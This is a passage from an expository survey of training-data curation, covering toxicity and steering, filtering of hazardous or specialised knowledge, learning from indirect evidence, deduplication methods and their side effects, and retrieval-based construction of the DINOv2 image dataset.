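Entanglement is hard to measure directly in a real model because the number of features is unknown, so Li and colleagues used linear probes. They took 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups with human ratings of toxicity. They ran these statements through two of the models, one trained only on C4 and one trained with 25% 4chan text. For each attention head, one of the many small units that work in parallel in each layer, they fitted a probe on four-fifths of the statements and tested it on the rest.

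Average probe accuracy was higher in the model that had seen 4chan, but only by about one percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), so the model trained on C4 alone still had a readable category of toxicity. The 4chan model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which may matter more because the correction that Li and colleagues tried next works on those heads. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's best toxicity direction, about six were toxic words in the C4 model and about 11 in the 4chan model.

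### Toxic output before and after steering

Steering changes a model's internal computation while it generates text. Li and colleagues took the 30 attention heads that best distinguished toxic from harmless text and shifted their outputs away from toxicity at each step. They tried three strengths and had each model continue prompts from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to elicit toxic endings. They scored the continuations with the Perspective API. In the table, toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the last two columns give each model's prediction error on ordinary web text, which shows how much steering damaged the model.

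| Steering | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Error, C4 only | Error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic on both tests. With steering of any strength, it was less toxic than the C4 model.

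Comparing the rows makes the 4chan model look better than it is, because the same strength of steering damaged it more. Strong steering raised its error from 2.62 to 3.23, which is an 84% increase in perplexity. It is fairer to compare settings that do similar damage. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model still did much better. Weak steering brought it to 16.3 with an error of 2.65, while the C4 model reached only 19.8 with an error of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the two models were close, with the 4chan model scoring 14.3 at an error of 2.85 and the C4 model scoring 13.3 at 2.88.

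With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%. Above that share, toxicity increased again but stayed below the C4 model's level. The reason for the reversal is unclear. Li and colleagues recommend finding the best share by experiment, since it may differ for larger models and datasets.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common post-training method that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, produced a similar curve. After DPO, toxicity on ToxiGen was 38.9 for the C4 model, 27.5 with 10% 4chan text, 26.9 with 15% and 29.3 with 20%. After ordinary fine-tuning on sample dialogues, the difference almost disappeared, with scores of 39.3 for the C4 model and 37.5 for the best of the others. The benefit of pretraining on toxic text therefore depends heavily on the post-training method.

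Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts designed to make them produce harmful answers. Strong steering cut the success rate of these attacks from 80% to 46% in the C4 model and from 82% to 38.5% in the 10% 4chan model. With 200 prompts, the difference between 46% and 38.5% could be due to chance.

The practical lesson for curators is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A developer who releases a pretrained model without further training should expect 4chan text to make it more toxic. The case for keeping such text applies only if the model is then post-trained with a method that can use a clearer category.

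### Removing specialised knowledge

Toxicity is more a way of speaking than a body of facts. Developers who worry about dangerous uses mainly want a model to lack certain facts, and deleting training data has worked better for that than for toxicity.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about hazardous biology. They chose to err on the side of removing too much. Their strong filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in midtraining, the short late stage that uses selected data. For the filtered models, they repeated a little of the remaining text so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

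O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model can score well while knowing little. The researchers therefore made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no clear decline.

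The filtered models lacked specific facts about the subject, but they answered questions about a relevant scientific paper well when the prompt included its summary. They had presumably learned most of what they needed to understand the summary from ordinary English and the rest of biology.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from training data and tried to keep biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They compared dropping whole documents with removing only the medical tokens. If a news story contains one sentence about a disease, the token-level method removes that sentence and keeps the rest.

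The largest model trained with token filtering, which had 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering slightly lowered its performance in biology but not in other subjects. When asked medical questions, the model still produced medical words but rarely used them correctly, as in "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

The effect grew with model size. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead, the effect was much weaker, and the fraction was about 1/30.

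### Viral proteins

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues found the same trend in models that learn from proteins instead of text. The UK AI Security Institute published their study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, in October 2026. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the models learn by predicting amino acids hidden from them. The team trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a standard collection of proteins and on versions of it without viral proteins.

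Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with each increase in size. At 650 million parameters, filtering raised the prediction error by roughly 0.4 nats. For all other proteins, it changed the error by no more than 0.008 nats at any size.

In a second test, the models had to rank mutations by their effect on a protein. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they improved on both viral and other proteins. The filtered models improved 99% as much on other proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones. Filtering clearly lowered performance on viral proteins at the two largest sizes but made no significant difference in the smaller models, which were not very good at the task to begin with.

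Filtering had a larger effect on larger models because the unfiltered models learned more about viruses as they grew, not because the filtered ones got worse. This fits the finding from the experiments with fictional biographies that larger models store rarer facts. It also explains why the decline was uneven across viruses. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, and this family accounted for about 78% of the decline in the largest filtered model, among families with enough test data.

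Fine-tuning restored the lost performance cheaply, so filtering alone does not durably protect a model that anyone can download and modify.

Models trained on the filtered data also learned something about viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict which parts of a folded protein touch each other. On viral proteins, filtering lowered the precision of these predictions by only 2.8 percentage points in the largest model. Viral proteins fold by the same physics as other proteins, so the model probably learned much of what it needed from the proteins that remained. Filtering also did less harm to predictions of whether a mutation destabilizes a viral protein than to predictions of how well the virus functions with that mutation, which fits this explanation.

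### Learning from indirect evidence

Linguists have studied this kind of learning closely, because they can delete every example of a grammatical pattern and then check whether a model still accepts it. They call the deleted examples direct evidence. Indirect evidence is any other text that helps the model learn the pattern.

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases like "a beautiful five days". English normally puts the number first ("five beautiful days") and doesn't use "a" with a plural noun. The unusual pattern appears in only 2,448 of the 11.5 million utterances in BabyLM, a corpus of about 100 million words meant to approximate the amount of language a child encounters.

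Misra and Mahowald tested models on new phrases of this type. For each phrase, a model had to prefer the correct version to four faulty ones, such as "a five beautiful days" or "beautiful five days". Random guessing would get all four comparisons right 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus succeeded on about 70% of phrases. After they removed all 2,448 examples from the corpus, new models trained on the remaining text still succeeded on 47%.

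The search may have missed some examples, so the researchers tested whether a small number could teach the models a pattern. They replaced 300 of the examples they had found, about 12%, with a scrambled pattern that English doesn't allow. This was more than they thought the search could have missed. If so few examples could teach a pattern, the models should have become better at the scrambled one, but the results hardly changed. The researchers also trained models on text in which every example had the scrambled order "five beautiful a days". These models learned the scrambled pattern less well, at 37%, than other models had learned the real one without seeing it, so something else in English must support the real pattern.

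Misra and Mahowald looked for that support by also deleting related phrases. Models trained without phrases that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way", assigned the missing pattern a much lower probability. Deleting phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they look more like the missing pattern. Deleting a much larger amount of random text didn't have a comparable effect either. A curator who searched for text resembling the target could easily have removed the wrong phrases.

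These experiments relied on guesses about which phrases might matter. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead used influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions would change if a particular training sentence counted for more or less. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside the direct examples, picked out the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5% of a corpus drawn from Wikipedia), and trained new models without those sentences.

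For all 15 patterns, removing the indirect evidence for a pattern lowered accuracy on it more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points, with a range from 3 to 44. Accuracy on other patterns fell by a median of only 0.3 points.

A filter that looked for the pattern itself would have missed most of the influential sentences. Direct examples made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any pattern, and less than 19% for 14 of the 15 patterns. The indirect evidence shared few words with the test sentences but often had part of the same grammatical structure.

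### The limits of indirect evidence

Indirect evidence doesn't always teach a model what a phrase means. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) reports that small models trained on BabyLM learned something about where the rare phrase "let alone" can go in a sentence, but not its meaning. In "She can't boil an egg, let alone roast a goose", the phrase implies that roasting a goose is harder. The models didn't learn this implied ranking, even when the examples were still in the data. If deletion leaves only the form, a model could use a phrase fluently and still get its meaning wrong, much like the filtered model that produced medical words.

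Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, describe further evidence on both sides. In a 2024 experiment by Oba and colleagues, models learned how to use invented words from direct examples but not from indirect ones. In 2026, two teams suppressed facts about particular people and things by removing or disguising mentions of them and retraining the models. But one of the teams found that removing sentences containing both halves of a fact didn't fully account for what the models learned. In another study, models recalled some facts whose halves had apparently never appeared together. The researchers suggested that the models had guessed a common answer or drawn on related facts.

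A model can sometimes infer a fact that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distances and directions between known cities and five places with code names such as "City 50337". None of the statements identified City 50337 as Paris, and the known city in each was at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded place. Afterwards the model could often name the country City 50337 was in and a food eaten there, without having any of the distances in the prompt or writing out its reasoning.

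Treutlein and colleagues set four other tasks of this kind. For example, models finetuned only on the results of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased, and models finetuned only on inputs and outputs could write the mathematical function connecting them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task that both were tested on. However, the ability was unreliable, and the models failed to learn some of the functions.

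The Paris experiment is weaker evidence about deletion than it might seem. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris in pretraining, including its location and its food, so it only had to connect a new name to a category it already had. Deleting a subject before pretraining removes the category as well as the name. The experiment also supplied thousands of consistent clues about a handful of places, whereas the clues to a deleted fact may be few and scattered across the web.

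### When deletion works

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities. By knowledge they mean precise facts that come from a small part of the training data. A propensity, such as a tendency to insult people, doesn't require precise facts, so a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. This would explain why their filter worked while filtering for toxicity has had mixed results.

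The grammar experiments suggest that, for removal to work, the model must also be unable to infer the missing material from the remaining data. A model can't infer the serial number of a particular stove from other text, so deleting every document that contains the number should be enough. But it can partly infer a grammatical pattern from related patterns, so a curator would have to delete examples of those too, which might damage what the model learns about the rest of the language.

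Deletion can also have an intermediate effect, leaving a category in place but making it less distinct. When Rathi and Radford fitted probes to their filtered models, they found that the models could still separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as unfiltered ones, and the small difference shrank in larger models. But the probes had trouble separating text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a filtered model can find the edge of the missing subject just by distinguishing familiar text from unfamiliar text. This doesn't help with divisions inside the subject, where everything is equally unfamiliar.

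The same explanation may account for the difference between medicine and toxicity. Medical text contains many words and phrases that are rare in a filtered model's training data. Toxic text mostly combines ordinary words in hurtful ways, so it doesn't stand out as unfamiliar, and a model needs examples to learn to distinguish it from other text.

Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Both had lost medical knowledge, but only the model trained without medical tokens learned to treat medicine as a separate category in its behaviour.

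If a developer deleted all pages about gas stoves, the model would therefore probably lack details that appear only on those pages, such as how to adjust the burner on a particular stove. It would probably still have a category of stoves, because recipes, novels and pages about electric stoves often mention them. It might recognise a question about gas burners as unusual but fail to distinguish one type of burner from another.

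In the medical and protein studies, deletion had a greater effect as models grew. But GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring facts that its training data never stated, so larger models may also recover more of what a filter removes. The filtering experiments don't show which effect would be stronger in a leading model today, because none of the filtered models had more than 6.9 billion parameters.

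## Removing duplicates

Deduplication removes repeated material regardless of subject. The same photograph of a gas stove may appear on thousands of shop websites, and if all the copies are kept, a model trains on it thousands of times. Once a curator deletes the extra copies, the photograph counts no more than any other. How much this changes the training data depends on what the curator treats as a copy.

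### Matching words

The simplest method removes identical documents. A program computes a hash for each document, which is a short code that is the same whenever the content is the same, and keeps one document per code. This misses passages repeated in otherwise different documents. To find those, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, joined a corpus into one string and sorted every position in it by the text that follows, which puts identical passages next to each other. In C4, 7.18% of tokens belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens that also occurred elsewhere. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times.

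A single changed word can defeat exact matching, and much repeated web text comes from templates that differ only in a name or a date. Curators therefore also measure how many word sequences two documents share. If A and B are the sets of word sequences in two documents, their Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of word sequences found in both divided by the number found in either. For example, "this gas stove has four burners and a large oven" and the same sentence with "five" instead of "four" each contain nine two-word sequences. They share seven of the 11 different sequences, so their similarity is 7/11, or 0.64. With five-word sequences, which are more commonly used, they share only "burners and a large oven", and the similarity falls to 1/11, or 0.09. The same change in the middle of a 500-word document would leave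 a similarity of 0.98, so this test is more likely to miss near-duplicates when they are short.

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so curators estimate the similarity with a method called MinHash. It assigns a pseudo-random number to every word sequence and records the smallest number in each document. The sequence with the smallest number is equally likely to be any of those in the two documents combined, so the probability that both documents have the same smallest number is their Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with many different numberings and sorts the results into r buckets of b numbers each. Two documents match if they agree on every number in at least one bucket. For documents with similarity s, the probability of a match is

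1 − (1 − sᵇ)ʳ

*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web corpus, uses FineWeb's settings of five-word sequences and 14 buckets of eight numbers each. Two documents with a similarity of 0.5 then have a 5% chance of matching, compared with 77% at 0.75 and over 99.9% at 0.9.

Lee and colleagues found near-copies in C4, including two advertisements with almost the same wording, one for flights from Halifax to Basel and the other for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik. Dropping one of them loses hardly any unique wording, but it removes a mention of two places.

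### Matching meanings

Two photographs of one stove from slightly different angles have few pixels in common, so in *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) match such images by their embeddings. They embed every image with a CLIP model and divide the embeddings into 50,000 clusters. Within each cluster, they compute the cosine similarity of every pair and treat pairs above a threshold as duplicates. From each group of duplicates, they keep the image farthest from the centre of the cluster. Clustering keeps the computation manageable because they compare only images in the same cluster.

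They applied this to LAION-440M, a set of 440 million captioned web images. A similarity threshold of 0.97 left 72% of the images, 0.93 left 63%, and 0.74 left only 20%. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. At very high similarities, most matched pairs are the same picture with different margins, crops or colours. At lower similarities, more pairs show different things of the same kind, such as two golden retrievers in two parks. With a low threshold, the method therefore thins out whole categories as well as removing copies.

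Which images count as duplicates also depends on the embedding model. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) removed duplicates from the data for DINOv3's predecessor. They used embeddings from a model built to detect copied images, which should place two edits of one photograph closer together than photographs of two different dogs. They compared each of 1.3 billion web images with its 64 nearest neighbours and linked every pair with a similarity above 0.6. They kept one image from each linked group, which left 1.1 billion. Links can form chains, so two images that hardly resemble each other may end up in the same group if a third resembles both. The 0.6 threshold isn't comparable with SemDeDup's thresholds, because the two embedding models arrange images differently.

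Oquab and colleagues then removed images that were too similar to the training or test images of the benchmarks they planned to use. They lowered the similarity threshold to 0.45, so that more pairs matched, and discarded whole groups of matching images instead of keeping one from each. This removed about a third of the pool, more than removing ordinary copies had, and left 744 million images for a later retrieval step. The totals don't show which categories shrank.

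### How the counts change

Suppose a pool contains 9,000 images of gas stoves and 1,000 of clay stoves. The clay stove images are all different, but the gas stove images are 200 photographs that each appear 45 times. Removing exact copies leaves 200 images of gas stoves and 1,000 of clay stoves, so the share of clay stove images rises from 10% to 83%.

Now suppose the curator also deduplicates by meaning, using an embedding model that was trained on few clay stoves and gives them all similar embeddings. If the similarity threshold keeps only one of every 20 clay stove images but all the gas stove images, 50 clay stove images remain, or 20% of the total. As with CLIP filtering, a gap in the older model's training data can leave the next model with fewer examples of the same thing.

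Deduplicating text also changes how often facts appear. Merullo and colleagues counted every appearance when estimating their frequency thresholds for linear representations, so we can't tell from the thresholds whether a thousand copies of one sentence help as much as a thousand different sentences. If copies help less, deduplication might do little harm to a model's representation of a relation even when it greatly reduces the count.

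### Memorisation and copied images

The clearest effect of deduplication is that models copy less of their training data. Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions, then had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the generated tokens were in runs of at least 50 tokens copied from the training set. This fell to 0.19% after removing near-copies and 0.14% after removing exactly repeated passages. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text at least as well as the model trained on the original.

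*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that deduplication reduced these models' memorisation of sequences that appeared up to about 100 times in the original data, but didn't help with those repeated more often. This is probably because every practical method misses some near-copies, and text with hundreds of copies is more likely to have some left.

Lee and colleagues suggest that deduplication might cause a model to learn content without its source, though they didn't study what deduplication might damage. Websites that reprint a text often repeat the line saying who wrote it, and removing repeated passages could delete that line and leave the rest.

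OpenAI found the same link between copies and memorisation in image generators. Its researchers used a predecessor of DALL·E 2 to generate images for 50,000 prompts from the training set, and found a few hundred that reproduced a training image. Almost all were simple graphics, and every one had many near-copies in the data. The researchers removed near-copies by grouping images into clusters and comparing only images in the same cluster. Because this misses duplicates that fall into different clusters, they repeated the clustering five times on different samples. In a test on part of the data, this raised the share of duplicate pairs found from 85% to 97%.

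Deduplication deleted almost a quarter of the dataset. OpenAI then trained two models with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the deduplicated data. Human raters slightly preferred the second model, and OpenAI found no copied images when it repeated the search.

However, many of the deleted images differed in ways that matter. The data might include drawings of the same clock at one o'clock, two o'clock, and so on. Such a series encourages a model to memorise the clock, but it may also teach the model to tell the times apart, since nothing else in the picture changes. A manufacturer's photographs of the gas and electric versions of one stove would be useful for the same reason, but deduplication might keep only one. OpenAI worried that losing such images would hurt the model but reported only the overall ratings, which could stay high even if the model got worse at drawing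 clocks.

### Which copy to keep

Once a program has found a group of duplicates, it needs a rule for which copy to keep. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports that NVIDIA removed about 30% of its training videos, keeping the copy with the highest resolution. The rule hardly seems to matter in general tests. Abbas and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet changed by less than 0.2 points depending on whether they kept a random image from each group or the one nearest the centre of the cluster.

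Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested in *FairDeDup* whether the choice of which duplicate to keep affects how well a model recognises different groups of people. They trained one CLIP model on the 375 million pairs of LAION-400M that were still available and another on the half that SemDeDup kept. For a third model, they also removed half the data but chose differently among the duplicates. To choose, they wrote 110 descriptions of people combining age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity, and embedded them as text. Within each cluster, their program finds the description that the images kept so far match least well, then keeps the duplicate that best matches that description.

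They tested the models on FACET, a set of photographs of people in 52 classes, mostly occupations. If a model correctly labels 80% of male drummers but only 60% of female drummers, the gap for that class is 20 percentage points. The table gives the average gap across classes and then the largest gap in any class.

| Groups compared | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine | 10.4 / 30.3 | 11.3 / 34.6 | 10.9 / 29.8 |
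| Lighter and darker skin | 10.0 / 35.4 | 11.2 / 34.2 | 10.5 / 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger | 6.3 / 26.8 | 5.9 / 23.0 | 7.5 / 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | 9.8 / 25.2 | 9.6 / 24.8 | 8.7 / 15.3 |

SemDeDup widened both gender gaps but slightly narrowed the age gaps. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on every measure except the average gap between middle-aged and younger people. Top-five accuracy on ImageNet was 89.7% for both deduplicated models and 89.9% for the model trained on the full dataset, so it doesn't reflect any of these differences.

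The average gaps changed by little more than one point, and some of that may be noise because there was only one model per dataset. The largest gaps changed more but are less reliable, because a class could be included with only 25 people from each group. Slyman and colleagues also ran both methods on the FACET photographs. SemDeDup lowered the share of people not labelled masculine from 32.9% to 31.9%, while FairDeDup lowered it to 32.3%. This is better evidence that SemDeDup disproportionately removes smaller groups, because the result held across ten repetitions. FairDeDup still uses CLIP to determine which images match "woman" or "older", so it can reproduce CLIP's stereotypes.

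There is less evidence about objects than about people. Abbas and colleagues compared a model trained on all of LAION-440M with one trained on the 63% that remained after deduplication. With deduplication, accuracy rose by 15.3 points on handwritten digits, fell by 6.4 points on a set of aerial photographs, and hardly changed on ImageNet. But accuracy rose by 3.7 points on another set of images taken from above, so it is hard to say that deduplication damaged aerial images as a category. The comparison also doesn't show how many copies of each kind of image were removed.

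### When deduplication makes no difference

Tabular foundation models predict missing entries in tables, such as house prices. In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such models on 1,732 real datasets and on the 1,535 left after they removed exact copies. The results were statistically indistinguishable. For example, on one measure of classification, where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.9757 with the copies and 0.9752 without them.

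Shaheen and colleagues attribute this to how the models train. Each step uses a randomly chosen column as the prediction target and a new selection of rows, so a second copy of a table rarely produces the same exercise twice. Removing redundant columns within tables did help. In one version, dropping columns until no two had a correlation above 0.9 raised the share of variation explained in numerical predictions from 81.5% to 82.0%. Duplicates seem to matter when they repeat the same training exercise, as two copies of a web page do for a language model.

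### How far to go

Some repetition is a sign of value, although early work treated thorough deduplication as an improvement with no clear drawback. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open language model, notes that a page can recur because it contains a common template, a crawler visited it several times, or people liked an article enough to repost it. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that shrinking the DCLM corpus by drawing documents at random gave much better models than removing duplicates across the whole corpus before drawing. Without deduplication, a document with many copies is more likely to be drawn, so the heavily copied documents in this corpus were probably better than average. The corpus had already gone through DCLM's quality filter, which may have removed most of the worthless templates.

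In unfiltered text, the number of copies is a fairly good indicator of whether a repeated passage is useful. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) inspected repeated passages at Tencent. Those with very many copies were mostly menus, copyright notices and advertisements, while those with few copies included ordinary paragraphs and quotations.

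Engineers can also change the number of copies without meaning to. Searching a whole corpus for repeated passages takes too much memory, so they often split it into parts and search each part separately. Wang and colleagues analyse a version that keeps a passage only if it occurs once in its part. If a passage has C copies spread at random over N parts, the expected number that survive is

C(1 − 1/N)ᶜ⁻¹

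where the exponent is C − 1. With 100 parts, about 37 copies of a passage with 100 copies survive, but a passage with 1,000 copies will probably disappear altogether. How much a phrase counts in training would then depend on how the engineers divided the work. Wang and colleagues instead count copies across the whole corpus and set the number to keep by a formula, which keeps a smaller share of passages that are very common or long. Of the methods they tested, this gave the best overall benchmark results.

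Other developers remove the copies but record how many there were. *FineWeb2* uses this count to decide which documents to repeat in training, which helped even in languages where deduplication alone had done little. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) also recommends using the recorded frequency when sampling, and warns that keeping only one version of a document loses the wording of the others. All this work measures general performance, so it doesn't show whether particular categories become clearer.

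Leaving duplicates in the training data can considerably worsen a model's predictions. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data in which repeated documents always made up 10% of the tokens. They varied the number of repeated documents, repeating each one more often when there were fewer of them. An intermediate number of repeats did the most damage, roughly 155 for their largest model (344 million parameters). At that point, the model predicted new text only as well as one trained without repeats using 67% of the computation. A model with 34 million parameters did worst at about 1,400 repeats.

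*CuraWeb* (2026) argues that repetitive pages also crowd out rare technical knowledge, which would directly affect the long tail. Its pipeline deletes pages with similar meanings. To keep more of the technical documents, it replaces the usual fixed similarity cut-off of 0.95 with a weighted vote on pairs with similarities between 0.90 and 1.

What counts as a duplicate may also change as models improve. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured the direction in which 1,000 English documents and their translations into Chinese, French and German would each push a model's weights during training. In weaker models, the directions for a document and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English documents, but they became more alike as models got stronger. Stronger models therefore come closer to treating a text and its translation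 as duplicates.

Larger corpora also contain more texts with nearly the same meaning. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million documents from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. They found that as the sample grew beyond roughly ten million documents, each document's similarity to its nearest neighbour rose much faster than expected from the trend in smaller samples. They couldn't train models large enough to test the effect of translations directly, so they used exact repeats instead. When the pool of documents was limited, their larger models lost more performance than the smaller ones.

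*FineWeb2* deduplicates each language separately, so translations of the same text stay in the dataset. A curator could remove these translations by matching meanings across languages, which would save computation, but would have to choose which language to keep. If the curator usually kept the English version, a multilingual model might still learn the facts but see fewer examples of how people express them in Telugu or Swahili.

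## Building image datasets by retrieval and balancing

Retrieval selects the images in a raw pool that resemble a reference set, called the seed dataset, whereas filters and deduplication remove items from the pool. It suits models that train on images alone, since it needs no captions. For years, most such models had trained on ImageNet with the labels removed. *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data* (2019) was an early attempt to learn from uncurated images. According to Oquab and colleagues, who built DINOv2, such attempts usually produced much worse embeddings because the quality and diversity of the data were not controlled.

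DINOv2 is self-supervised, meaning it learns from a task made from the images themselves. Roughly, one copy of the network receives part of a photograph and is trained to match the output of a second copy that receives a different part. The task uses no labels, so human categories reach the model mainly through the choice of photographs.

### Fetching images that resemble a seed

After removing duplicates, Oquab and colleagues had a pool of 744 million web images. They used an earlier self-supervised model to embed both these images and those in their seed datasets, then used two methods to select images from the pool.

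For seed datasets with more than a million images, they retrieved the nearest neighbours of every seed image by cosine similarity. They took four neighbours per image for Google Landmarks, a collection of photographs of famous places, and for ImageNet-22k, the full ImageNet collection of 14.2 million photographs in about 22,000 classes. They took 32 per image for ImageNet-1k, the thousand-class subset used as the standard benchmark, to make it a core part of the dataset. Taking more neighbours per image still seemed to give good matches, but more of the retrieved images were then neighbours of several seeds.

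Smaller seed datasets would have contributed very little this way. For these, the researchers divided the pool into 100,000 clusters, took 10,000 images from each cluster that matched more than three seed images, and kept at most a million images per seed dataset. A set of 3,680 photographs of cats and dogs matched enough clusters to supply 2.75 million images, which the cap reduced to one million, or about 270 per seed photograph. A set of 397,121 photographs of museum objects matched enough clusters to supply 62.9 million, which the cap reduced to fewer than three per seed photograph.

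A photograph of a clay stove could enter the dataset only if it was close to a seed image or shared a cluster with several seed images. Having millions of such photographs in the pool would make no difference if no seed image resembled them.

### ImageNet's share of the dataset

The finished dataset, LVD-142M, contains 142 million images. The shares below follow from the counts that Oquab and colleagues published.

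| Source | Images (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k itself | 14.2 | 10.0% |
| Retrieved with ImageNet-22k | 56.8 | 40.0% |
| Retrieved with ImageNet-1k | 41.0 | 28.8% |
| Google Landmarks and images retrieved with it | 7.9 | 5.6% |
| Mapillary street scenes | 1.4 | 1.0% |
| Retrieved with smaller datasets | 20.8 | 14.6% |

ImageNet and the images retrieved with it make up 78.8% of the total. The counts for nearest-neighbour retrieval are exact multiples of the number of seeds, so they presumably include an image each time it was retrieved. The number of different images may therefore be lower.

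ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database in which researchers at Princeton University grouped English words by meaning into sets called synsets. ImageNet's makers collected photographs for thousands of noun synsets and had people check that each photograph matched its synset. ImageNet includes photographs of whippets, for example, because WordNet has a synset for whippets.

Deleting the labels doesn't undo this selection, and retrieval enlarges it. Retrieval added an average of about 41,000 web images for each of the thousand classes in ImageNet-1k. At that average, the hundred-odd dog breeds together account for over four million images, and the single stove class for about 41,000. Some of the retrieved images may not show the right object, but they are the ones the retrieval model placed closest to the ImageNet images.

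That model had also trained on ImageNet-22k, without labels. The model used to retrieve images was a pretrained encoder, and people had selected its training images class by class, although Oquab and colleagues write that they used no pretrained encoder, metadata or supervision to filter images.

### What retrieval changed in DINOv2

To test LVD-142M, Oquab and colleagues trained the same 1.1-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps on it, on 142 million random images from the uncurated source, and on two versions of ImageNet-22k. In the table, "reduced" means ImageNet-22k without the thousand benchmark classes. The scores are percentages. For ADE20k, which tests labelling every pixel in a scene, the score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the correct ones.

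| Test | Random web images | ImageNet-22k | ImageNet-22k, reduced | LVD-142M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 83.3 | 85.9 | 85.3 | 85.8 |
| iNaturalist 2018 (species) | 68.0 | 81.1 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| Places205 (scenes) | 67.2 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 67.6 |
| Oxford landmarks | 54.3 | 62.5 | 58.7 | 64.6 |
| ADE20k | 48.5 | 46.6 | 46.2 | 47.7 |

Curation raised accuracy on species by 14.3 points but barely affected scenes. Because iNaturalist, the species benchmark, was not a seed dataset, Oquab and colleagues take the result as evidence that scale and diversity help even in areas the curators didn't target. The second column suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the seed datasets already covered species. ImageNet-22k contains a great many plants and animals, and training on it alone, with a tenth as many images, already reached 81.1%.

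The model trained on random images did best on ADE20k, although ADE20k was one of the seed datasets. Its 20,210 images matched clusters that supplied 20.7 million web images, and the cap reduced these to one million. A random fifth of the pool would contain about four million of those 20.7 million. The comparison is rough because other seed datasets brought in more scenes, but retrieval may well have given the model fewer images of ordinary rooms and streets than random sampling would have.

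### Why simple clustering doesn't balance a pool

Retrieval adds only images that resemble the seeds. In *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) tried to balance a pool without choosing any target. They first showed that balance matters by resampling ImageNet so that class sizes followed a power law, proportional to 1/rᵅ for the class at rank r. Accuracy fell from 82.7% with equal classes (α = 0) to 74.2% at α = 1 and 57.0% at α = 2, where the largest class would hold about 61% of the images.

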